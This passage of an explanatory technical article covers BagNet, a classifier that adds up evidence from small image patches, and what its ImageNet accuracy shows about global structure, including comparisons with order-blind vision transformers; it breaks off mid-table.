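# Bag-of-local-features networks and how little global structure ImageNet accuracy requires

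## What ImageNet asks and what counts as global structure

A bag-of-local-features network is an image classifier that collects evidence from many small square patches of a photograph and adds it up regardless of where each patch lies. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) revived this idea, which is older than deep learning, with a neural network called BagNet. BagNet ignores how a picture's parts are arranged, yet it comes within a few points of VGG-16, a standard network from 2014, on ImageNet, the field's usual test of image recognition. This was surprising because such networks were commonly thought to assemble edges into parts and parts into whole objects.

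### The classification task

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, about 14 million by 2014, organised by the noun categories of WordNet, a lexical database of English. ImageNet accuracy nearly always means accuracy on a much smaller subset used for a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this subset, which since 2012 has had 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The organisers gathered the photographs from Flickr and search engines and paid crowd workers to confirm that each one contained the labelled object. No class includes another, but many are closely related, including 120 breeds of dog.

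Each photograph has one label, even if it shows several things. A picture labeled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a program that outputs "apple" has not really made a mistake. The competition therefore allowed five guesses. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose label is among the first five guesses, and top-1 accuracy is the share whose label is the first guess. Older papers often report the error instead, which is 100% minus the accuracy. Random guessing would give a top-5 accuracy of 0.5% and a top-1 accuracy of 0.1%.

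People do not find the task easy. One annotator, who had practised on 500 images, had a top-5 error rate of 5.1% on a sample of 1,500 images, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014. Another annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, had an error rate of 12.0% on a smaller sample. Fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, accounted for 37% of the first annotator's errors but only 7% of GoogLeNet's.

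ImageNet classification is scored only on the class name. A program does not have to locate the object, trace its outline or work out how its parts connect. It can use any regularity that separates the 1,000 classes, including regularities in the background. Russakovsky and colleagues found signs of this when they took, for each class, the best result of any competition entry from 2012 to 2014. Classification accuracy was 96.4% on very large objects, such as mosques and steel arch bridges, but fell to 73.4% when the program also had to draw a box around the object. They concluded that distinctive backgrounds were helping the classifiers. They also found that accuracy was 90.5% on objects without surface texture and 94.6% on objects with a little, after equalising the size of the objects in the image. These are correlations across classes, so they do not show which cues any particular network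 used.

### From pixels to class scores

A neural classifier for this task ends in 1,000 numbers, one for each class. These are the logits, and a higher logit means more evidence for that class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(ℓ(c)) / Σₖ exp(ℓ(k))

Here ℓ(c) is the logit of class c, and the sum runs over all 1,000 classes. Softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one but keeps their order, so top-1 and top-5 accuracy depend only on how the logits rank.

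A convolutional network computes its logits through a stack of layers. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes a weighted sum over a small window of the layer below, commonly 3 by 3 positions, with the same weights everywhere in the image. The region of the input image that a unit depends on is its receptive field. With 3 by 3 windows, a first-layer unit has a receptive field of 3 by 3 pixels. A second-layer unit depends on 3 by 3 first-layer units whose windows overlap, so its receptive field is 5 by 5 pixels, and a third-layer unit's is 7 by 7.

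A layer with a k by k window increases the height and width of the receptive field by (k − 1) × j pixels, where j is the distance in pixels between neighbouring units of the layer below. Many networks include layers that skip every other position. Each of these doubles j for the layers that follow, so after the first doubling a 3 by 3 window adds four pixels instead of two. With dozens of layers and several doublings, the last units of an ordinary deep network have receptive fields that cover the whole input, typically 224 by 224 pixels. BagNet's design relies on 1 by 1 windows, which do not enlarge the receptive field.

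The architecture sets a unit's receptive field, which is only an upper limit on how much of the image the unit uses. A unit whose receptive field covers the whole photograph may in practice respond to only a few pixels in the middle, so finding out what it uses requires experiments on the trained network.

### Bags of visual words

Before deep networks, the most successful classifiers for large image collections worked from local features with little or no record of their position. Csurka, Dance and colleagues, in *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints*, set out the method in four steps:

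1. Find distinctive points in every image, some hundreds per picture, and describe the surroundings of each point by a list of numbers. They used the SIFT descriptor, 128 numbers that record how brightness changes in eight directions within each cell of a 4 by 4 grid.
2. Sort the descriptors from the training images into clusters with the k-means algorithm. The centre of each cluster becomes one "visual word", and the centres together form the vocabulary. On a collection of 1,776 images in seven classes, 1,000 words gave a good balance of accuracy and speed, and 2,500 did only slightly better.
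3. Assign each descriptor of a new image to the nearest visual word and count how often each word occurs.
4. Pass this vector of counts to a classifier that has learned from labelled examples.

The name comes from text retrieval, where a "bag of words" represents a document by its word counts and ignores their order. O'Hara and Draper (2011) explain in *Introduction to the Bag of Features Paradigm for Image Classification and Retrieval* that the vector of feature counts likewise discards the features' relative locations, scales and orientations. Zhang (2007) calls such models "orderless" and contrasts them with parts-and-shape models, which represent the spatial relations between components as well as their appearance. A visual word need not correspond to anything a person would name. Csurka and colleagues warn that their words do not necessarily mean "eyes" or "car wheels", and they point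 out that earlier researchers had clustered local descriptors to classify textures.

A linear classifier has one weight per visual word for each class, and it scores a class by multiplying each word's count by its weight and adding the results. Since every descriptor is assigned to exactly one word, each descriptor adds its word's weight to the score, whatever else the image contains. Csurka and colleagues tried two classifiers, naive Bayes and a support vector machine. The logarithm of the naive Bayes score also has this additive form, but a support vector machine's score has it only if the machine is linear. In a nonlinear one, the effect of one more occurrence of a word can depend on all the other counts.

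Brendel and Bethge put the best ImageNet result of this family at up to 75% top-5 accuracy. Published results support this figure. Sánchez and Perronnin (2011) reached 74.3% on the 2010 competition data in *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*, and a team from the same laboratory won the 2011 competition with 74.2%. A year later AlexNet, a deep convolutional network, reached 83.6%.

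Counting visual words alone would probably have scored lower than 75%. Sánchez and Perronnin used Fisher vectors, which record both how many descriptors fall near each visual word and how they are distributed. The strongest systems of those years typically combined Fisher vectors with a spatial pyramid, which restores coarse position information by dividing the image into regions and recording each one separately.

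### Locality, order-blindness and additivity

A bag of visual words with a linear classifier has three restrictions that are easy to confuse, and a photograph of a bicycle illustrates the differences between them.

A local feature depends on one small image patch. In a picture of a bicycle, it can respond to a hub, a stretch of chain or the place where a spoke meets the rim, but not to the whole frame, which does not fit inside the patch.

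Order-blindness means that the classifier's output does not depend on where the features occur in the image. If both wheels moved to the top corner of the picture and every feature otherwise stayed the same, the output would be the same. The restriction does not apply within a single patch, so a feature can still distinguish a spoke that touches the rim from one that stops short of it.

Additivity means that each patch contributes a fixed amount of class evidence, whatever the rest of the image shows. A wheel adds as much evidence for "bicycle" in an empty field as beside a saddle and handlebars. Brendel and Bethge conclude that a picture of five unconnected wheels would carry more evidence for "bicycle" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

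A single formula contains all three:

ℓ(c) = (1/N) Σₚ w(c) · f(xₚ)

Here xₚ is the image patch at position p, f turns it into a list of features, w(c) holds the weights of class c, and N is the number of patches. The model is local because f takes only xₚ as input, order-blind because w(c) is the same at every position, and additive because the sum has no term for combinations of patches. One can lift each restriction while keeping the other two. Applying f to the whole image removes locality, giving each position its own weights removes order-blindness, and replacing the sum with a nonlinear, order-independent function of all the features removes additivity.

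| Model | Local | Order-blind | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual words, linear classifier | yes | yes | yes |
| Visual words, nonlinear classifier | yes | yes | no |
| Visual words in a spatial pyramid, linear classifier | yes | no | yes |
| BagNet | yes | yes | yes |
| ResNet-50 | no | no | no |

ResNet-50, in the last row, is the standard deep network from which Brendel and Bethge derived BagNet. It also averages its final features over all positions and applies a linear classifier, so the formula above describes it if f can take the whole photograph as input. But then the other two restrictions no longer limit the model either. A final feature of ResNet-50 can encode that two wheels stand side by side with a frame between them, and averaging such features does not remove that information. Order-blindness and additivity restrict how a model uses the image only over distances greater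 than its features can span.

### What the task requires and what networks do

BagNet bears on two questions. The first, about the task, is how accurate a classifier can be on ImageNet without access to global structure, meaning relations between parts of the image too far apart to fit in one patch. A single classifier that meets all three restrictions is enough to set a lower bound, because the accuracy it reaches does not require global structure, regardless of how other classifiers work. Higher accuracy may or may not require it.

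The other question is whether ordinary trained networks such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50 classify photographs by adding up local evidence. We can't tell from BagNet's accuracy, because two classifiers can reach the same accuracy by different means, and a network may learn to use outlines even where it could have managed without them. Brendel and Bethge also claimed that many networks follow "at least in part a similar bag-of-feature strategy", but they supported this with separate experiments on those networks. Brendel put the claim modestly in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, saying that deep learning was a leap from the older methods, but a shorter one than some people had hoped.

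An experiment from the same group in Tübingen framed the debate over ordinary networks. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories; four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. A substantial fraction of the images were hard for both people and networks. A critique published in 2025 disputes the conclusion that such networks are biased towards texture.

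The distinction between shape and texture differs from the one between global and local. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as fur or elephant skin, and object shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form. They add that a texture can contain shapes. For example, one bottle is an object, but a picture full of bottles side by side is a texture, and some of their texture images were of this kind. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that one can think of texture as "shape at a fine scale".

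We therefore need to distinguish texture, local shape and global shape. Texture is a pattern that repeats across a region. Local shape is a contour small enough to fit in one image patch, such as an eye or the tip of a beak, and it need not repeat. Global shape is the form that contours make together over distances larger than a patch. A classifier that recognises birds by their beaks relies on local shape, so it would still recognise them in a cut-up photograph if the beaks were whole.

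## BagNet: a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches

BagNet is a modified ResNet-50. Brendel and Bethge kept the network's blocks, depth and linear classifier, and changed the layers that determine how much of the image each final feature covers. They released three versions, BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33, each named for q, the width in pixels of the square patch on which a final feature depends. On a 224 by 224 pixel input, this patch covers 0.2% of the image in BagNet-9, 0.6% in BagNet-17 and 2.2% in BagNet-33.

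### From ResNet-50 to BagNet

ResNet-50 starts with a convolution with a 7 by 7 window and a pooling layer that keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. It then has 16 blocks, arranged in four stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3. Each block contains three convolutions. The first has a 1 by 1 window and reduces the number of channels, the numbers a layer computes at each position. The second has a 3 by 3 window and combines neighbouring positions. The third has a 1 by 1 window and quadruples the number of channels. The block then adds its input to the result.

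Only the middle convolution of a block enlarges the receptive field. In the notes to the released code, Brendel describes the change as replacing most of the 3 by 3 convolutions with 1 by 1 convolutions. In BagNet-33, the first block of each stage keeps its 3 by 3 convolution and all the later blocks lose it, according to *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025). A 1 by 1 convolution followed by a 3 by 3 convolution replaces ResNet-50's opening layers.

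A 1 by 1 convolution mixes the channels at one position, and a nonlinear function follows it, so a stack of these layers acts as a deep network that processes each position separately. BagNet can therefore compute complicated functions of a patch, including ones that depend on how its lines and colours are arranged. This is the main difference from older bags of visual words, which described patches with fixed formulas such as SIFT.

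The parameter counts of the released models confirm this description. A 3 by 3 convolution from n channels to n channels has 9n² weights and a 1 by 1 convolution has n², so each replacement removes 8n². In the four stages of ResNet-50, n is 64, 128, 256 and 512. Replacing the 3 by 3 window in every block except the first of each stage makes 12 replacements and removes 7,274,496 weights. The new opening layers have 27,648 more weights than the old one. PyPI's *Image classification and segmentation models for Gluon*, a catalogue of pretrained networks, lists 25,557,032 parameters for ResNet-50. BagNet-33 should therefore have 18,310,184, which matches the catalogue exactly. BagNet-17 has 2,097,152 fewer, or 8 × 512², so it also replaces the remaining 3 by 3 window in the fourth stage. BagNet-9 has a further 524,288 fewer, or 8 × 256², so it replaces the one in the third stage as well.

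The network represents each patch as 2,048 numbers. A linear classifier turns these into evidence for each of the 1,000 classes, and BagNet averages each class's evidence over all patches to get the logits. BagNet does not assign patches to a vocabulary of visual words. Brendel and Bethge write that they could have added this step but saw no benefit for interpretability.

### How the patch width comes about

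*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives mathematical derivations for convolutional networks in general. For a plain stack of layers, the growth at each layer adds up to a receptive field of r pixels:

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁)

Here kₗ is the window width of layer l and sₗ is its stride, the number of positions by which the window moves at each step. The product in brackets is the spacing, in pixels, of the units below. Only the 3 by 3 layers count, because k − 1 is zero for the others:

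| Layer with a 3 by 3 window | Product of earlier strides | Pixels added | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening convolution | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| First stage | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Second stage | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Third stage | 4 | 8 | 17 |
| Fourth stage | 8 | 16 | 33 |

BagNet-9 has the first three of these layers, BagNet-17 the first four and BagNet-33 all five. The first three strides in the table follow from the published patch widths. If we call these strides s₁, s₂ and s₃, BagNet-9 has a receptive field 5 + 2s₁ pixels wide, which equals 9 only if s₁ = 2. Similarly, 9 + 4s₂ = 17 gives s₂ = 2, and 17 + 8s₃ = 33 gives s₃ = 2. The stride of the fourth stage does not affect the patch width, but a stride of 1 fits the figure in PyPI's catalogue of about 16.4 billion multiplications per image. A stride of 2 would have reduced this to about 12 billion.

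Neighbouring patches in a BagNet start 8 pixels apart. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph gives BagNet-33 a grid of 24 by 24 patches, or 576 in all, while ResNet-50 ends with a grid of only 7 by 7. BagNet-33's patches overlap heavily, and a typical pixel away from the border lies in about 17 of them. BagNet-9's patches barely overlap, since neighbours share only one row or column of pixels.

Image borders can also give a network information about position. Many networks surround the image with zeros, called padding, so that windows at the edge have something to cover, and these zeros can affect the features computed there. berenslab's *BagNets v2*, an updated version of the released code, adds padding, according to its notes, whereas the original trimmed the larger of two grids where a block adds its input to its output. Every patch in the original therefore lies wholly inside the photograph,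 and the network applies the same function to each. In the updated version, the same pixels can produce different features at the edge than in the middle, so the network is order-blind only away from the border.

According to the same notes, the opening 1 by 1 convolution is redundant because no nonlinear function separates it from the 3 by 3 convolution that follows, and two linear operations in a row are equivalent to one. The updated version leaves it out, as did the diagram in the original paper.

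### Averaging and classifying in either order

BagNet can average the 2,048 features over all patches and then apply the classifier, as ResNet-50 does, or it can classify every patch and then average the evidence. The two orders give the same logits. If f(xₚ) is the feature vector of patch p, w(c) the weights of class c, b(c) a constant for that class and N the number of patches, then

w(c) · [(1/N) Σₚ f(xₚ)] + b(c) = (1/N) Σₚ [w(c) · f(xₚ) + b(c)]

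The weights can move inside the sum because multiplication distributes over addition, and the average of N copies of b(c) is b(c). Arranged on the grid of patches, the terms on the right form a heatmap for class c, and the average of the heatmap is the logit. The equation would not hold with a nonlinear classifier. Brendel and Bethge contrast BagNet with a network by Oyallon and colleagues (2017), which also started from small receptive fields (14 by 14 pixels) but placed a nonlinear classifier on top.

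A small invented example has four non-overlapping patches, two features and two classes. The first feature responds to wheel rims and the second to handlebars. The weights on these features are 1 and 2 for "bicycle" and 2 and −2 for "unicycle", and the constants are zero.

| Image patch | Rim feature | Handlebar feature | Evidence for "bicycle" | Evidence for "unicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front wheel | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
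| Rear wheel | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Handlebar | 0 | 6 | 12 | −12 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1.5 | 5 | 1 |

Classifying each patch and averaging the results gives logits of 5 and 1. Applying the weights to the average features gives the same logits, since 1 × 2 + 2 × 1.5 = 5 and 2 × 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1. Softmax turns them into a probability of 98% for "bicycle". If the handlebar moves to the bottom of the picture, the grass to the top and the wheels between them, the rows of the table change order but their averages do not, so the logits and the probability stay the same. This holds for all 24 arrangements of the four patches.

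The example also shows how a heatmap can mislead. Both wheels contain evidence for "bicycle", so a heatmap for that class would highlight them, but they contain twice as much evidence for "unicycle". If grass covered both wheels, the logits would be 3 and −3, and the probability of "bicycle" would rise to 99.8%. A heatmap shows exactly where the evidence for one class comes from, but explaining why one class beats another requires subtracting the second class's heatmap from the first.

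In real photographs the patches overlap, so they cannot be rearranged as freely as in the table. If someone cuts a photograph into four equal tiles and rearranges them, the 176 of BagNet-33's 576 patches that straddle a cut will contain different pixels. These patches produce new features, so the logits will usually change somewhat, even though the network ignores where each feature occurs.

If two edits to a photograph are far enough apart that no patch contains both, together they change a BagNet logit by exactly the sum of the changes each would cause alone. This holds even when patches overlap. Brendel and Bethge later used this property to compare BagNet with ordinary networks.

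### Training

Brendel and Bethge trained BagNet on ImageNet with the standard script from Torchvision, a software library for image recognition. The script used stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of training images, with 256 images per batch. They started with a step size of 0.01 and divided it by ten every 30 passes through the training data. The script scaled each photograph so that its shorter side was 256 pixels, then cropped a random 224 by 224 pixel square from it.

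BagNet was trained only on labels for whole photographs, not for individual patches. Because the logit is an average over patches, training on a tench photograph pushed the evidence from every patch equally towards "tench", including patches of water, sky or the angler's jacket. Giving large evidence to patches that appear equally often in all classes does not lower the error, so the network learned to give it to patches that are more frequent in one class than in others, whether or not they show the object.

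### Accuracy

BagNet-17 reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5%, which Brendel and Bethge describe as AlexNet's level. BagNet-33 reached 87.6%, only 2.5 points below the 90.1% they measured for VGG-16 and far above the best result from the older bags of visual words, about 75%. BagNet keeps the restrictions of those older models, so replacing hand-designed features with learned ones was enough for most of the progress from 2011 to VGG-16.

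Top-1 accuracy is less flattering. Three later measurements exist, and they differ from one another:

| Source | BagNet-9 | BagNet-17 | BagNet-33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI, original weights | 40.4% | 55.2% | 63.6% |
| Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* | 41.4% | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| berenslab, original weights at full precision | not given | not given | 66.7% |
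| berenslab, retrained weights | 46.1% | 58.3% | 65.5% |

The notes to *BagNets v2* give a likely reason for part of the spread. Some layers of the original models are "dead", meaning that their weights are nearly zero and setting them to exactly zero does not change the output. These layers cause no problems at full precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. Recent graphics processors often save time by calculating with about three digits, and the rounding errors from the dead layers then propagate through the network. With the same weights and images, berenslab measured a top-1 accuracy of 66.7% for BagNet-33 at full precision, 64.2% in a reduced format called TF32 and 58.0% in mixed 16-bit precision. Newer releases of PyTorch use TF32 by default where the hardware supports it, so a researcher can get a lower result without noticing.

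Doshi and colleagues' 61.3% lies between the two reduced-precision results, so rounding may explain it, but this is a guess. Differences in image scaling and cropping could have had a similar effect. Their results for the two smaller models are within a percentage point of PyPI's. The retrained BagNet-33 has no dead layers and scores about 65.5% in all three number formats, so that score is the safest single figure for 33-pixel patches.

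PyPI lists a top-1 accuracy of 73.4% for VGG-16, so BagNet-33 trails it by between 7 and 12 points, depending on the measurement. The "few points" that separate the two networks refer to top-5 accuracy, which can still count a prediction as correct when the classifier finds the right group of classes but picks the wrong member. Even the top-5 gap depends on who trained the networks. It is 6.6 points in PyPI's catalogue because the maintainers trained their own, better VGG-16, which reached 91.7%, and measured the original BagNet-33 at 85.1%.

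Ordinary networks have also improved since 2019. PyTorch's *How to train state of the art models using torchvision latest primitives* describes a training recipe that brought ResNet-50 to 80.9% top-1. Doshi and colleagues list 84.1% for one version of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned its features without labels. A vision transformer divides the image into square tokens and lets every token exchange information with every other. BagNet-33 is 17 to 23 points behind this version of DINOv2.

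These comparisons are unfair to BagNet because the better models differ from it in training as well as in access to the whole image. berenslab retrained BagNet with nearly the old recipe: 90 passes through the data, stochastic gradient descent and a step size that falls by a factor of ten every 30 passes. It wanted to remove the dead layers, and did not add the longer training and stronger image distortions that help newer networks. How much a modern recipe would improve BagNet is therefore unknown, and 65.5% may not be the limit of what 33-pixel patches allow.

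In the retrained models, widening the patch from 9 to 17 pixels adds 12.1 points of top-1 accuracy, and widening it from 17 to 33 pixels adds 7.2. The second gain is smaller even though both steps nearly double the width. Each step also adds parameters, so a small part of each gain may come from the larger network.

### Speed

BagNet is slower than ResNet-50, the network it is based on. With 224 by 224 pixel images in batches of 64, Brendel and Bethge measured about 155 images per second for each of the three BagNets and 570 for ResNet-50. They attribute the difference to BagNet's smaller amount of downsampling. ResNet-50 quickly shrinks the grid it computes on, so its last stage works on 49 positions, compared with 576 for BagNet-33.

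The operation counts in PyPI's catalogue are consistent with this explanation. ResNet-50 takes 3.9 billion multiplications per image, while each BagNet takes about 16 billion, roughly the same as VGG-16. BagNet has fewer parameters than ResNet-50 but uses each one at many more positions. Patch width has little effect on the number of multiplications, which is why the three versions run at about the same speed.

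### Many patches with modest evidence

BagNet-33's high accuracy could depend on a few patches with extreme evidence, or on many patches that each contribute a little. Brendel and Bethge tested this by changing the values in its heatmaps before averaging them. In one test, they raised all values below a threshold to the threshold and left higher values unchanged. In the other, they set values below the threshold to zero and values above it to one.

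After the second change, the score of a class is the share of patches whose evidence exceeds the threshold. A patch with very strong evidence for "tench" counts the same as one that barely exceeds the threshold. At some thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 percentage points of the unmodified network. They concluded that the size of the values is not decisive.

This brings BagNet even closer to the old method of counting visual words. It also suggests that the classifier does not need rare patches that decide the class on their own, since the binary version cannot give such patches extra weight. However, the result holds only for well-chosen thresholds, and a loss of 3 to 4 points is larger than the 2.5-point gap between BagNet-33 and VGG-16 in the same paper. Limiting how much one patch can contribute also helps defend against attackers, who could otherwise produce extreme evidence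 by controlling a small region. Some defences against adversarial patches build on BagNet for this reason.

### Which patches decide

For an ordinary network, one can only estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the answer. Class activation maps, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2015, look much like BagNet's heatmaps and also rely on swapping the order of averaging and classifying. But their features come from the whole image, so pixels in one corner of the image may cause a high value in another corner of the map. Each value in a BagNet heatmap depends only on the pixels in its q by q patch.

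The heatmap's values are exact only for whole patches. They do not show how much each pixel in a patch contributed, and in BagNet-33 each pixel contributes through many overlapping patches. The heatmap also does not explain why a patch counts as evidence, since a deep network computes the patch's features. Brendel and Bethge used "interpretability" to mean only the way a model combines evidence from patches into a decision about the image.

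In the heatmaps of ten randomly chosen test images, most of the evidence lay around the outlines of objects, such as a pair of paddles, or on distinctive details, such as the glowing edges of a carved pumpkin. In animals, eyes and legs contributed a good deal. The forest behind a deer contributed almost nothing. Ten images are too few to show that BagNet generally ignores backgrounds, and the next experiment produced a counterexample.

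For that experiment they ran the networks on all validation images and collected, for several classes, the seven patches with the most evidence from photographs of that class and the seven with the most evidence from photographs of other classes. The second group shows which patches can lead to errors:

- Book jackets owe their evidence mainly to the text on the cover. Text on T-shirts and websites also counts as evidence for a book jacket.
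- The keys of a typewriter often count as evidence for a handheld computer.
- For the tench, a large freshwater fish, the patches often show fingers in front of a greenish background. Photographs of this class typically show an angler who holds up the catch like a trophy, so hands predict the label well.
- Beaks identify flamingos, and storks have beaks that look similar in a small patch.
- The place where a suit meets the neck identifies a groom, though men in suits appear in many other classes.

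Printed text is close to a texture, since it repeats over a surface. A beak or a collar is a local shape with a definite contour. The fingers are not part of the fish, so they are neither its texture nor its shape. BagNet's success therefore does not show that texture alone is enough for ImageNet, because its patches can contain any information that fits into a small square.

Brendel and Bethge also examined photographs that both BagNet-33 and VGG-16 misclassified. BagNet classified one labelled "cleaver" as "Granny Smith", a green apple. The three patches with the most evidence showed the edges of sliced cucumber, which look like the edge of an apple when nothing else is visible. A photograph of a thimble contained patches that resembled a gas mask. Large letters in a photograph of a miniskirt led to the prediction "book jacket", and a green blanket had a texture like guacamole. Each error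 makes sense when one sees only the patches, but a view of the whole object would have ruled it out.

The patches with the highest evidence are the extremes of a large collection, and the test with binary heatmaps suggests that a typical decision depends on many patches with weaker evidence. The examples give good reason to think that BagNet can use a cue such as fingers, but they do not show how much of its accuracy on tench photographs comes from that cue. Measuring this would require covering the hands in all the tench photographs and counting the errors.

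Brendel and Bethge proposed medical imaging as an application, because a doctor could see which spots in a scan led to a diagnosis. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues tried BagNet-33 on 1,371 magnetic resonance images for distal myopathy, a group of inherited muscle diseases, and on a public collection of breast ultrasound images. They added a ResNet-50 to supply information about the whole scan and combined the two networks' features with a mechanism that weights image regions. The combination classified more accurately than either network alone. Seven radiologists then judged its maps of important regions, and the study reports that the maps still fell short in anatomical precision and clinical usefulness. This is weak evidence against BagNet's own heatmaps, because a model that mixes in features from the whole scan no longer adds up independent patches, and its maps lose the exactness that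 made BagNet attractive. Also, only five of the muscle images had an expert's outline of the diseased area for comparison. According to the notes to *BagNets v2*, black areas, such as those around photographs of the retina, can cause artefacts in the heatmaps, and the added padding is meant to reduce them.

### What the accuracy proves

BagNet-33 reaches 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet using only evidence from small patches. This is a lower bound on what local evidence can achieve, and a better model limited to such patches could only raise it. A network can therefore reach this accuracy without learning how the parts of objects fit together.

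BagNet can still use spatial relationships within a patch, so Brendel and Bethge overstate their conclusion when they write that tasks like ImageNet can be solved "without any notion of spatial relationships". Because the patch has a fixed size in pixels, a small object in the distance may fit entirely inside one, and BagNet can then recognise its whole outline. Such cases are probably a minority, since Brendel and Bethge note that most objects fill much of the image, but they did not report accuracy by object size.

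Training BagNets with several patch widths on a new set of images shows how accuracy on other tasks grows with patch width. If a narrow patch already gives high accuracy, a network can do well on the task without learning global structure. Brendel and Bethge recommended this check for designing tasks that local cues cannot solve. Doshi and colleagues used BagNet in this way, and it scored close to chance on their pairs of images that differ only in the arrangement of their parts. Low accuracy is harder to interpret than high accuracy, because it may result from either poor training or a lack of information in the patches.

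ResNet-50 scores 77.9% top-1 in PyPI's catalogue and BagNet-33 scores 63.6%. The 14-point gap could come from ResNet-50's larger receptive fields, its sensitivity to the order of parts over long distances, interactions between distant parts, its 7 million additional parameters or its different training run. The gap therefore does not measure how much global structure contributes to accuracy. BagNet also imposes locality, insensitivity to order and additivity all at once, so its score can't be used to determine which of them lowers accuracy the most.

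BagNet shows that a network of similar accuracy could classify images by adding up evidence from small patches, but not whether VGG-16 or ResNet-50 actually works this way. It is weaker evidence about networks that score 80% or more, because no BagNet in these measurements comes near that figure.

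## Models that give up only order, only patch size or only interaction

Comparing BagNet with models that have only some of its three restrictions can indicate how much each restriction reduces accuracy. The comparisons are rough because the models also differ in size and training, but some of the differences in accuracy are too large to be explained by training alone.

### Transformers without position embeddings

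A vision transformer cuts a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into 196 tokens of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each token into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the common "Base" size, ViT-B. Its main operation, attention, computes for each token a weighted average over all tokens:

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ v(xⱼ), where aᵢⱼ = exp(q(xᵢ) · k(xⱼ) / √d) / Σₘ exp(q(xᵢ) · k(xₘ) / √d)

Here xᵢ is the vector of token i, q, k and v are learned linear functions, and d is the length of the vectors that q and k produce. The weight aᵢⱼ is large when q(xᵢ) and k(xⱼ) point in similar directions, so a token that contains part of a wheel rim can draw on tokens elsewhere that contain spokes. The formula doesn't use location, so reordering the tokens only reorders the outputs, and a classifier that averages the outputs gives the same logits. The classic design encodes location only through the position embedding, a vector added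 to each token before the first layer.

A transformer without position embeddings is exactly invariant to the order of its tokens, but it is neither local nor additive. After one round of attention, each token's vector can depend on the whole image, and each token's contribution depends on the others. The arrangement of pixels within a token still matters, as it does within a BagNet patch.

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* and also tested it without position embeddings, a variant they described as a "bag of patches". As a quick measure of accuracy, they froze the trained network and fitted a linear classifier to its features with only five labelled images per class. ViT-B scored 61.4% without position embeddings and 64.2% with them. Embeddings that encoded rows and columns separately, or the distances between tokens,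 scored about 64.0%, so the method of encoding positions made little difference. These figures are not comparable with ordinary top-1 accuracy, for which the classifier learns from all the training images.

*An Image Is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with full training on ImageNet. ViT-B reached a top-1 accuracy of 82.8% with learned position embeddings, 82.7% with fixed sine and cosine embeddings, and 81.2% with none, so removing information about patch order lowered accuracy by only about 1.5 points.

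BagNet-17 also ignores where its patches lie, and at 17 pixels wide they are almost the same size as a token, yet its top-1 accuracy is about 58%, 23 points below that of the order-blind ViT-B. Order-blindness cannot explain the gap, because both models have it. ViT-B has 86 million parameters to BagNet-17's 16 million and a much newer training recipe, which probably explain part of the gap. The other big difference is that attention combines information from distant tokens before the final classification, while BagNet only adds up each patch's separate contribution.

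### Why the small loss does not make arrangement useless

An order-blind network gives the same answer for a photograph and for every rearrangement of its tokens, but it might still work out the original arrangement. A photograph cut into squares is a jigsaw puzzle that usually has one sensible solution, because lines and colours continue across the cuts. Attention makes the pairwise comparisons between tokens that solving the puzzle requires. For example, a token with a spoke running off its right edge could give a high weight to the token where the spoke continues. If the pieces determine the picture, an order-blind network with enough capacity loses no information. BagNet cannot recover the arrangement this way because it never compares one patch with another.

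Neither group tested whether its networks infer neighbours in this way. The 1.5-point loss therefore measures the benefit of being given the positions and may understate the benefit of knowing the arrangement.

The result also depends on the size of the tokens. Each one holds 256 pixels in order, enough to show an eye or a few printed letters. If the tokens were single pixels, a transformer without position embeddings would receive only an unordered list of the photograph's colours, and it would almost certainly do much worse.

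### Removing position after training

A network that trains without position embeddings can learn to do without them. One that trains with them may come to depend on them, and Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, measured this dependence in finished networks. They set the position embeddings of four ViT-B models to zero, or shuffled them among the tokens, and did not retrain. The models differ mainly in their training recipes:

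| Training recipe | Intact | Embeddings set to zero | Embeddings shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k | 81.2% | 24.9% | 28.5% |
| AugReg | 78.6% | 28.3% | 29.7% |
| SAM | 81.0% | 40.0% | 23.1% |
| DeiT-III | 84.6% | 23.5% | 32.1% |

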